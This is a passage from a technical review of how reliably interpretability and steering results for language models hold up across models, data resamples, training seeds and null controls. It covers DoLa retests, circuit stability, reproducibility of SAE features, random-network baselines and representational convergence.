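| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 | −0.05 |

The mean change m is −0.001, and the standard deviation s is 0.030. With n = 10 models, the multiplier t for a 95% interval is 2.26, and the two intervals are:

- Confidence interval for the average: m ± t · s/√n, or −0.023 to 0.021
- Prediction interval for one new model: m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n), or −0.073 to 0.071

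The confidence interval suggests that DoLa changes MC1 by at most about two percentage points on average, but the prediction interval allows a gain or loss of seven points in an eleventh model. The average is therefore a poor guide for someone who wants to use DoLa on that model.

With 100 models and the same mean and standard deviation, the confidence interval would shrink to ±0.006, but the prediction interval would still be ±0.060. (A later section works out how many models different claims need.)

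Both formulas assume the changes follow a bell curve, which fits poorly when half of them are zero. A rougher method avoids that assumption. If the new model comes from the same population as the other ten, its change has a 9 in 11 (82%) chance of falling between their lowest and highest changes, −0.05 and +0.06.

The main table rounds each score to two decimals, so a change between two scores can be off by up to 0.01. The appendix gives four decimals, but its baselines differ from the main table's for three models. For Qwen 2 7B, the appendix baseline is identical to one of the DoLa results on all three TruthfulQA metrics, so it is probably a copying mistake. The appendix figures give a mean change of +0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.030, which leads to the same conclusion.

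Five of the ten models are Llamas and two are Qwens. Averaging the results by developer and treating the five developers as the independent units widens the confidence interval from ±0.022 to ±0.029.

Da Silva and colleagues also tuned DoLa on MC1, the metric in the table. They tried four ranges of layers with α at 0.1, then five other values of α with the best range. With α kept at the original 0.1, the mean change is −0.021 instead of +0.004, based on the appendix figures. Most of that difference is probably not due to chance, because α = 0 was the best value in seven of the ten models. But the average of about zero depends on this tuning, and so does the whole MC1 gain in Llama 1 7B, which scores 0.255 at α = 0.1, just below its baseline of 0.257.

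### What Llama 1 alone would have shown

Llama 1 7B is the only model in the retest that clearly improves on both TruthfulQA and FACTOR, which tests whether a model prefers the factually correct continuation of a news text. Its FACTOR accuracy rises from 58% to 63%. Pythia, the only other model whose MC1 score on TruthfulQA rises, loses three points on FACTOR.

The gain in Llama 1 7B, from 210 to 260 correct answers out of 817, is also too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. Even if all 210 originally correct answers had become wrong, a paired test would give p = 0.02, and with a more realistic overlap p would be much lower. A careful paper that tested only this model, with corrected scoring and proper error bars, would therefore have reported that DoLa makes language models more truthful.

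Testing several sizes of Llama 1 was not much help in predicting gains in other models. Chuang and colleagues reported MC2 gains of 23, 22, 13 and 18 points in the four sizes. Treating these as a sample of all language models gives a prediction interval of about 2 to 35 points, but of the nine other models in the retest, only Pythia has a corrected gain in that range. Part of the mismatch comes from the scoring error, but even with correct scoring, four sizes of one family can't show how much families differ. The MC1 results were a warning sign, with a rise of 6.6 points in the 7B model but changes of only 0.6, −1.2 and 0.3 in the larger ones. Chuang and colleagues attributed the one decrease to MC1 being a less stable metric.

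### Model, dataset or task

Da Silva and colleagues emphasize differences between models, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues had earlier come to almost the opposite view in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They used another common method on 40 datasets of two-option questions, most of them about a model's personality or opinions. Their steering vector is the average difference between the activations for the two answers. They added it at several strengths and defined steerability as how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose as the strength increased.

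Steerability varied a lot between datasets, and in several, steering shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on almost half the questions. But datasets that were easier to steer in Llama-2-7b-Chat also tended to be easier to steer in Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, with a rank correlation of 0.77. When Tan and colleagues used different prompts to make the vector and to apply it, the correlation was 0.59. They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

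That conclusion is too broad for two models, a limitation that Tan and colleagues acknowledge. A rank correlation also can't detect a difference in overall level. If Qwen had responded half as strongly as Llama on every dataset, the correlation would have been 1, even though the choice of model would have mattered a great deal.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, provides a better test, with results for every combination of 12 tasks and six models. The models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Nadaf made function vectors in a simpler way, by subtracting the average activation without examples from the average with examples. The variance of the 72 accuracies splits as follows:

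| Source of variation | All 12 tasks | Without the two hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 69% | 47% |
| Model | 14% | 24% |
| Particular combination of the two, plus noise | 17% | 29% |

The task matters most, which agrees with Tan and colleagues, but its share of the variation depends on the choice of tasks. Reversing the letters of a word and flipping the sentiment of a sentence worked badly in nearly every model, and dropping these two tasks cuts that share by about a third. All six models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so results probably vary less between models here than in the retest.

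Whether steering works on a given task can still depend on the model. Accuracy at naming a word's category was 0.09 in the base version of Llama and 0.90 in the base version of Gemma, and accuracy on capital cities ranged from 0.24 to 0.98. Someone who wants to steer one behavior in a new model therefore can't rely much on a high average share for "task".

Some of the variation seems to depend on what the model can already do. Within each of Nadaf's models, tasks with higher accuracy before steering also tended to have higher accuracy after it, with correlations from 0.73 to 0.87. Da Silva and colleagues found no clear link between the variation and the models' design, such as the number of layers and heads or the vocabulary size. For DoLa, they found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers often start to rise at the same layer, so contrasting with an earlier layer helps little.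 They suspected that a second stage of pretraining caused this, but OLMo already behaved this way early in its first stage.

### Variation that can be predicted

The retest's variable results are arguably not a failure if researchers can tell in advance where a method will work. A steering method that works for a third of concepts is useful if a quick test can identify those concepts, and researchers would learn something about how models represent concepts from finding such a test.

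Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a way to predict where steering will work. It applies the logit lens at every layer and records how often the top token is the correct answer. Across 24 pairs of answers, such as Europe and Asia or solid and liquid, accuracy at the best layer predicted how far steering could shift the model's answer, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Accuracy in Qwen-1.5B also predicted the effect of steering in Llama-8B, with a correlation of 0.85.

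Billa points out that concepts with accuracy near zero inflate these figures, because steering has almost no effect on any of them. Among concepts with accuracy above 0.1, the correlation stays between 0.84 and 0.93 in three models but falls to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. Only nine concepts remain in Pythia-2.8B and 12 in Gemma-2-2B, too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from zero.

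*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found two other predictors of reliability across 36 behavior datasets. Steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences used to compute the vector pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated the activations for the two answers well.

Billa's predictor doesn't work for every kind of steering. In ten of Nadaf's 72 combinations, steering worked even though the right answer rarely appeared among the logit lens's top ten tokens at any layer. For capital cities in the base version of Llama, steering reached an accuracy of 0.67, while the logit lens never exceeded 0.06. The two results may be compatible, because Billa's vectors affect the output fairly directly by pushing the model towards one particular answer, whereas Nadaf's specify the task and leave the later layers to compute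 the answer.

These predictors also mostly predict which concepts or datasets are easy to steer, while the main problem in the retest is predicting which models are. Billa's averages for five sizes of Pythia allow a rough check of whether logit-lens accuracy helps with this. Accuracy rises with each increase in size, but the average steering effects, from the smallest model to the largest, are 0.011, 0.038, 0.022, 0.030 and 0.037. The rank correlation between the two is 0.4, which means very little with only five models.

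In the ten MC1 results for DoLa, the baseline score does seem to predict the change across models. The two have a correlation of −0.83, so weaker models tended to gain and stronger ones to lose. Using the baseline narrows the prediction interval for a model with an average baseline from ±0.072 to ±0.043. For a baseline of 0.44, the highest in the table, the fitted line predicts a loss of about 0.05. However, this pattern was found after the fact in ten related models, and noise in the baseline creates a little of the negative correlation because the change is calculated by subtracting the baseline. Testing the pattern would require new models, with the predicted change for each one written down before anyone runs DoLa.

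## Circuits and attention heads under resampled data and new training seeds

Function vectors depend on finding the attention heads that carry a task, and the number of heads needed differed widely between models in the steering retest. Circuit research tries to map all the components and connections that a model uses for a task. This map can change when researchers resample the prompts, adjust the method, or retrain the model with a new pretraining seed.

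### How researchers find a circuit

One can draw a language model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the output, the attention heads and the MLPs (the feedforward part of each layer). An edge connects two nodes if one's output feeds into the other. GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 edges. A circuit is a small set of edges that accounts for how the model does a particular task.

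Activation patching measures how much one edge matters. Take the prompt "The war lasted from 1732 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32, and a corrupted version in which the war begins in 1701. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and then runs it on the first one again, replacing the value that one edge carries with its value from the corrupted run. The edge's score is the resulting change in some measure Y of the output, such as the probability of a correct year:

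S(e) = Y(x, with edge e taken from x′) − Y(x)

Here x is the original prompt and x′ the corrupted one. Scoring every edge of GPT-2 small on 100 prompts this way takes over three million runs, so researchers mostly use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the change from a gradient:

S(e) ≈ (value of e on x′ − value of e on x) · ∇Y

The gradient ∇Y is the rate at which Y changes as the edge's value changes, and a single backward pass gives it for all edges. The estimate is poor where Y doesn't change linearly with the edge's value, so a variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Researchers then average each edge's score over all the prompts and keep the edges with the largest effects.

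### A hundred resampled datasets

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as a statistical estimate that could differ with other data. They tested GPT-2 small and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks. One was Greater-Than, the task with years described above. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model must complete a text like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to" with the right name. In subject-verb agreement (SVA), it must choose between a singular and a plural verb. For each model and task, they made 100 bootstrap datasets and found a circuit on each. They did the same with newly generated datasets and, except for SVA, with paraphrased prompts.

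They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two circuits have ten edges each and share eight, the index is 8/12, or 0.67. If they share five, it is 5/15, or 0.33. The table gives the average over all pairs of circuits.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
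|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| SVA | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | |
| SVA | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | |

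Méloux and colleagues report a mean Jaccard index between circuits of 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for new prompts and 0.799 for paraphrases. Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges when the index is 0.56, and about 89% when it is 0.80.

The bootstrap mean somewhat overstates stability. GPT-2 small's circuit for SVA consists of a single edge, so its perfect score means little, and the mean without it is 0.50. That circuit is also the only one of the eight to pass 0.8, the minimum the researchers tentatively suggest for calling a circuit stable. On the five combinations that all three tests cover, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

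The bootstrap changes the circuits much more than new prompts do. This is odd, because a bootstrap is supposed to imitate the variation between new datasets of the same size, so the two columns should be similar. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than the individual edges are to sampling noise. But the datasets may have differed in size or difficulty. On IOI, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test but only 15% in the test with new prompts, which is hard to explain if the prompts were of the same kind.

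Some instability is unavoidable because an edge's effect itself varies between prompts. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but what remains can still change which edges make the cutoff. Suppose two edges have true scores of 0.100 and 0.095, and each has a standard deviation equal to its mean. With 100 prompts, their estimated scores are in the wrong order 36% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 prompts for the gap to reach two standard errors. If the cutoff lies between them, the circuit will often change when the prompts are resampled, even though the two edges are almost equally important.

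### How much the settings matter

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied parts of the method, such as how it estimates gradients, what replaces an edge's value, and whether it combines scores by sum or median. They compared each circuit with the most typical one, which they call the median circuit. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama, the index fell as low as 0.086. The two circuits have 10 and 28 edges, so they share three. For IOI it fell to 0.071, which corresponds to one shared edge. SVA was much less sensitive, with values from 0.53 to 1.

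Part of this comes from the index, which also penalizes differences in size. In the base version of Llama, one combination of settings produced an IOI circuit with 448 edges. It contains all seven edges of the median circuit, but the index between the two is only 7/448, or 0.016. Comparing circuits of a fixed size would avoid this problem.

Many of the Llama circuits don't work. For IOI in the instruction-tuned model, five combinations of settings kept between 3 and 12 edges, and each of the five circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts. The choice of edges made no visible difference, perhaps because the circuits are too small to do the task. If so, their instability isn't good evidence about larger circuits that do work. The same problem weakens the paper's conclusion that stability declines in larger models. Excluding single-edge circuits, its main table compares GPT-2 with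 Llama on only one task, and the two models differ in family as well as size.

### Unstable or impossible to identify

Méloux and colleagues distinguish unstable estimates from non-identifiable circuits. An estimate is unstable if it changes when the data or settings change, possibly because of noise that more prompts or a better method would remove. A circuit is non-identifiable if no amount of data could single it out. For example, if two heads in a model can do the same job, a circuit with the first head and a circuit with the second might both reproduce the model's behavior on every possible prompt. Méloux and colleagues measure instability, which they say is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it.

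One of their results for GPT-2 small does look like non-identifiability. Two IOI circuits, with 5 and 20 edges, have only one edge in common, but their predictions differ from the model's on 10% and 11% of prompts. However, this error rate hardly varies between settings in this model either, so it may be too crude to distinguish good circuits from bad ones.

Better methods can remove some of the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits found on each set in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. Its method, CEAP, gave more stable circuits than EAP-IG at similar accuracy, so the variation it removed came from the estimator.

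More data can't help if the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts in the dataset. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) split tasks into variants and found a circuit for each. A circuit from one variant worked on another variant of the same task in fewer than half of the pairs. A dataset that mixes variants could give a very stable circuit, but that circuit might not describe how the model handles any one variant.

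### Is there a stable core?

The Jaccard index counts all edges equally, but Méloux and colleagues note that weighting them by importance might reveal a stable "functional core" surrounded by edges that vary between circuits. Their results on Greater-Than in GPT-2 small partly support this. Across 330 circuits with different data and settings, only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges appeared. The most common edge appeared in 92% of the circuits, and four appeared in more than 80%, according to the paper's list of the most common edges (the number in its text is seven). *CIRCUS* (2026) sorts edges into core, contingent and noise by how often they appear under different settings.

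A circuit's effect can also be more stable than its edges. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds steering vectors from circuits of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. For one behavior, circuits built from two different draws of examples had a Jaccard index of 0.77, and their steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.90. For another behavior, the values were 0.58 and 0.97. The method averages over many features, so replacing a few of them changes the steering vector little.

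*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that, in one model on one task, circuits of a fixed size were more stable than random circuits of the same size (instability of 0.27 against 0.42), so they carry information. But the circuits differed in their functions as well as their edges. Agreement between their functions was 0.01, where 0 is chance, which is evidence against the circuits being different descriptions of a single mechanism. With so few models and tasks, it's still unclear how common a stable core is.

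### What counts as the same mechanism in two models

All these comparisons are within one model, where a given label always refers to the same edge. Head 3 in layer 5 of one training run has no particular relation to head 3 in layer 5 of another, so a Jaccard index between the two runs' circuits would be meaningless. Trott proposes five ways in which a mechanism in one model can correspond to a mechanism in another. The examples here concern previous-token heads, which attend from each token to the one before it.

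| Correspondence | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Functional | Both models have heads that do this job |
| Developmental | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| Positional | The heads are in the middle layers |
| Relational | The heads feed into induction heads in a later layer |
| Configurational | The heads occupy the same region of weight space |

Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Trott considers them a good candidate for a general mechanism because earlier research found the first four kinds of correspondence for them. Trott thinks only the functional kind is strictly necessary, but the others let researchers say how far a finding generalizes.

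Trott tested the developmental and positional kinds on previous-token heads in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine pretraining seeds at each size. At 16 points in training, Trott ran each model on ten stories and recorded the largest average share of attention that any head gave to the preceding token. At all four sizes, this share began to rise around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. On average, the curves correlated at 0.99 between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between models of different sizes.

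The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that start flat and then rise will be highly correlated. The checkpoints around the rise are also roughly a factor of two apart, so smaller differences in timing would be hard to see. Still, an onset that is consistent to within a factor of two is a real regularity in a run of 143,000 steps.

The position of the heads varied more. In the 14M model, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and positions matched even less well between model sizes. Trott found that attention to the previous token rose earlier and peaked higher in larger models. Some of this difference may be a selection effect, because the measure takes the highest value over all heads, and Pythia-410M has 384 heads while Pythia-14M has 24. The experiment measured only where the heads attend, not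 whether they have the same function, which is the one correspondence Trott treats as necessary.

### What a new pretraining seed changes

In the small models that researchers have trained several times, changing the seed mostly preserves what a model learns and when, but it often changes which heads and neurons are responsible for the learned behavior.

In the largest study of heads, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 50 copies each of 24 small designs with two, four or eight layers, and five copies each of two versions of GPT-2 small, for 1,210 models in total. For every head in one copy, they found the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention pattern, using cosine similarity averaged over 100 prompts. In an eight-layer model, the best matches had an average similarity close to 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70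 in layer 5. This dip in the middle layers appeared across the deeper designs and grew with longer prompts.

A score of 0.70 may be weaker evidence than it seems. Attention weights are never negative, so even two unrelated heads have a similarity above zero, and taking the best of eight candidates raises the score further. Without the score for unrelated heads, it's hard to tell how much of the 0.70 reflects a shared mechanism.

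Copies trained with AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, had clearly more stable heads than copies trained with Adam, although both predicted text with nearly the same accuracy. Circuit stability therefore depends partly on how the model is trained, and results from models trained with Adam may overstate the instability in models trained with AdamW. Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream, the running sum to which all layers add their output, is more stable than the heads. This is plausible, but they used a different similarity measure for the residual stream, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

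A new training seed can change a whole circuit with little effect on performance. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes small models that learn to match brackets, usually with specialized attention in layer 1. With one additional seed, the specialized attention appeared in layer 0, and the model reached comparable accuracy. In Trott's terms, the mechanism has a functional but not a positional counterpart.

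Most individual neurons don't reappear when a model is retrained with a new seed. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared five training runs of GPT-2 small over 5 million tokens. It counted a neuron as universal with respect to another run if the correlation with its best match there was at least 0.5 higher than with its best match in a randomly rotated version of the same layer. Three quarters of the way through training, an average of 5.7% of neurons met this criterion. The share was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6, so the exact percentage depends partly on the threshold. An earlier study of five GPT-2 seeds, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), found that 1 to 5% of neurons were universal and that most of these had a clear interpretation.

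The universal neurons may be unusually important. Nandan and colleagues report that switching them off changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off all the other neurons had very little effect. Taken literally, this means that 94% of GPT-2's neurons together contribute very little to its predictions. That would be so surprising that someone should repeat the experiment before relying on the result.

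Measures of whole models are more consistent across seeds. Accuracy and probe results were stable, as described earlier, and van der Wal and colleagues also found that Pythia models went through similar learning phases across seeds, except in the two outlier runs. Most of the linguistic information their probes detected appeared between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Both outliers were among the ten runs at 410 million parameters, so a researcher with a single run of that size would have had a one in five chance of studying an unusual model. That rate is very uncertain, since two out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

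These results would fit together if different seeds learn the same features but store them along different directions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for this, with evidence from a two-layer model and Pythia-70M. Two seeds' feature directions disagree, but rotating one model's activation space onto the other's makes them match. That would explain why a probe works in a new seed when refitted but not with its old weights. However, a rotation of Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, so the match is convincing only on features that weren't used to fit the rotation.

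*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on networks that learned mathematical group operations. The networks all used the same general algorithm, but the representations they used to carry it out varied between seeds.

### Sparse autoencoder features and the probe seed

Fitting an SAE also depends on a probe seed, so its features can change even when the model stays the same. The studies below vary only this seed.

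In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% in at most 5%, so the results were much closer to three quarters of features always reappearing than to every feature having a 75% chance. A comparison of only two SAEs couldn't have distinguished these possibilities.

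The same pattern appears in an earlier study, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features under a stricter rule that required both the encoder and decoder directions to match. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new SAE, only about 1% would be missing from all eight others. About 35% were missing, so some features are far less reproducible than others.

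Feature overlap between seeds tends to fall as SAEs get larger. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of features were shared in an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features that matched between seeds fell from 92% with 512 latents to 87% with 4,096 and 54% with 32,768. The largest SAE also allowed twice as many active latents per input, which by itself reduces overlap. But the number of matched features rose from 470 to 17,856, so the larger SAEs had many more reproducible features as well as more irreproducible ones.

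Stability also depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that an older type, which penalizes large latents, was more stable than the TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of latents active. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same. In GPT-2, fewer than 1% of the older type's features were unstable, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

Unstable features also seem to matter less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable and unstable features and measured how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token. Removing stable features worsened predictions much more, even though they removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for those being active less often. Many unstable features respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

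Unstable features rarely reappear individually, but together they span much the same subspace in every SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the plane but used different directions to describe it with each seed, so any one of these features had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. This resembles a non-identifiable circuit, since many sets of directions describe the same plane. In GPT-2, training the SAEs for longer reduced the share of unstable features at first, but it leveled off at about 8%. This would be expected if some of the instability comes from too little training and some from features that can't be identified individually, although the researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature.

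Interpretability is a poor guide to whether a feature will reappear in another SAE. Features shared by more SAEs had better explanations on average, but Paulo and Belrose also found clear explanations for features that appeared in only one. One such feature responded to definite articles and other common words in legal and formal text. Its explanation scored 0.91 out of 1 when tested on new text, but its counterpart in another SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 and responded mainly to punctuation.

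## Controls with no real signal: random networks and shuffled representations

Testing more models usually can't expose an error that is built into the method, as with DoLa's scoring error, but a null control can. It repeats the analysis where no real signal exists, for example on a network with random weights. If the result still appears, something other than the supposed signal must be producing it.

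### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett, Miller and Wolford put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found activity in parts of the salmon's brain that was significantly related to the task.

The apparent brain activity in the dead salmon came from multiple testing. A brain scan consists of many thousands of small volumes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one. In 50,000 voxels with no real activity, about 50 will reach p < 0.001 by chance. Correcting for the number of tests would have exposed the error. Scanning ten more dead salmon wouldn't have, because each would have had some significant voxels, though in different places.

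In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability research has a similar problem. (Three of the four researchers, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, also ran the study of resampled circuits.) They collect earlier cases in which a method gave plausible results on random networks. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output, can still look convincing after someone randomizes the network's weights. Researchers using sparse autoencoders have also found seemingly interpretable latents in untrained transformers.

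They also think the missing correction is only part of the problem. Many interpretability questions have no unique answer, as with non-identifiable circuits, and the more explanations are possible, the more likely it is that one fits by chance.

### A random network that predicts sentiment

Méloux and colleagues gave BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, averaging the activations over each sentence. Several principal components of these averages correlated with the sentiment labels at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted the labels better than chance in cross-validation.

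These two results probably have different causes. With 300 sentences, a correlation of only 0.11 reaches p < 0.05, and about 5% of unrelated components will pass that threshold. Testing many components in every layer will therefore produce some false positives, as testing many voxels did in the salmon fMRI study.

The probe's success is less likely to be due to chance, because it had to predict sentences it wasn't trained on. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence carries information about its words, and a word like "terrible" reveals a lot about a film review. The probe may well detect a real signal that comes from the text rather than from anything BERT learned. A probe like this would then work on any language model, trained or not.

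### Testing a probe against random networks

Méloux and colleagues turn this into a hypothesis test:

1. Choose a score T for the method, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out data.
2. Apply the method to the trained network and record the score, T_obs.
3. Make B copies of the network with the same architecture but new random weights.
4. Apply the whole method to each copy, including fitting a new probe, and record its score.
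5. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network, and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies with T ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to both the numerator and denominator of the p-value counts the trained network as one of the possible results of random computation. This keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level and prevents p from being zero.

They tried the test on three probing tasks with 20 random networks each:

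| Task | Model | Result against guessing | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences | BERT | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences | BERT | Large effects | Much smaller effects, significant only in the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of places from their names | Pythia-160M | Raw word embeddings already far better | Final layers clearly better |

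With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If one random network matches the trained one, the p-value rises to 0.095. The sentiment result therefore shows only that in each layer, at least one of the 20 random networks did as well as BERT. A typical random network may have done worse, and BERT's advantage grew in the later layers.

The test also can't reach significance after correcting for the number of layers. With 12 layers, the simplest correction requires p below 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks. Comparing BERT's best layer with the best layer of each random network takes only 19, because it searches the layers of every network in the same way.

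For the geography task, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained word embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. They report that the embeddings alone reach an R² of about 0.12 and that random layers lower this to about 0.38, so at least one of those figures must be wrong. They also report that the final trained layers score about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, which is still strong evidence that training added geographical information.

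### Why random networks are a low bar

Méloux and colleagues call passing this test "a very low bar". A trained network differs from a random one in almost every respect, so beating the random network shows that training made a difference but doesn't identify which one. For example, one of Nyoma's deception probes could pass easily by detecting only the role-play in the deceptive prompts, which a trained model presumably represents much better than a random network does.

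A stronger control keeps more of the trained model and removes only what the claim is about:

| Control | What it keeps | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | The activations carry some information about the labels |
| All weights random | The architecture and the input text | Training made the property easier to predict |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Also the learned vector for each word | The trained layers add something to the word vectors |

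None of these controls rules out role-play as the explanation. Ruling it out requires test data in which honest and deceptive prompts have the same format, or a comparison model that can follow role-play prompts but lacks the ability in question. An earlier training checkpoint might work as the comparison model if the ability appears late enough in training.

The right control also depends on the method. Méloux and colleagues suggest randomly rotating the activations as another control. This would be useless for an ordinary linear probe, which can rotate its weights to match and reach the same accuracy. It would make more sense for testing a claim about individual neurons, because a rotation mixes them together.

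Controls can be too strict as well. If a random network preserves enough of the input for a probe to score nearly 100%, a trained network can't do noticeably better, even if it computes the property and uses it. When the two networks tie, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the trained network learned anything, but it may still have learned the property.

### Do models converge on the same representations?

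Null controls have also changed the evidence for a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola at MIT proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, models' internal representations converge on a shared model of the world as the models become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. If this is true, interpretability findings might carry over more easily between capable models.

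Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes the main experiment, in which Huh gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and their captions to language models, then compared the resulting representations. Similarity rose steadily as the models became more powerful.

Since activation vectors from different models aren't directly comparable, researchers compare the relations between samples instead. A common global measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA):

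CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per sample and each column shifted to mean zero. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is high when pairs of samples that are similar in one model are also similar in the other, and it equals 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

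Mutual k-nearest neighbors is a local measure. For each sample, it finds the k most similar samples in each model and computes the fraction that appear in both lists. If k is 10 and the lists share three samples, that sample scores 0.3. The overall score is the average over all samples.

### How width and depth raise similarity scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One reason is width, the number of entries in each activation vector.

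XᵀY compares every column of one model with every column of the other. With 1,024 samples, two unrelated columns will typically have a correlation of about 0.03 in either direction. CKA squares these values, so positive and negative errors can't cancel. Two models with 4,096 columns each have almost 17 million pairs, so even tiny squares add up to a large total.

For two sets of independent Gaussian noise with n samples and width d, the expected CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 samples, this gives 0.20 at a width of 256, 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.80 at 4,096. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so their CKA is usually inflated less. But Gröger and colleagues also found inflation in real vision models, where the score that shuffled data could reach rose with the combined width of pairs from the same family (correlation 0.88).

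The chance level of mutual nearest-neighbor overlap does not depend on the width of the representations. Two unrelated models share on average k/(n − 1) of their k nearest neighbors among n samples, which is 0.0098 for k = 10 and n = 1,024.

Depth adds a second bias because nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers compare every pair and report the highest score. Choosing the best probe layer for evaluation awareness creates the same selection bias, but here the number of comparisons is the product of the two depths. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while a 24-layer vision model and an 80-layer language model have 1,920. In a simulation with pure noise, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest CKA rose with the number of layers.

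Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on 800 reasoning problems and found a mean CKA of 0.612 for trained models but 0.864 for randomly initialized ones. They conclude that much of the apparent convergence comes from architecture. Width could also account for much of it, since independent noise with 800 samples and a width of 4,096 would give a CKA of about 0.84.

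In the same study's smallest group, the five problems that every model in the main set solved, CKA was 0.912. Usama and Chang warn that the sample is small, but this value is almost meaningless, because CKA is so inflated at five samples that noise of the same width as the representations would give 0.999.

### Shuffling the samples

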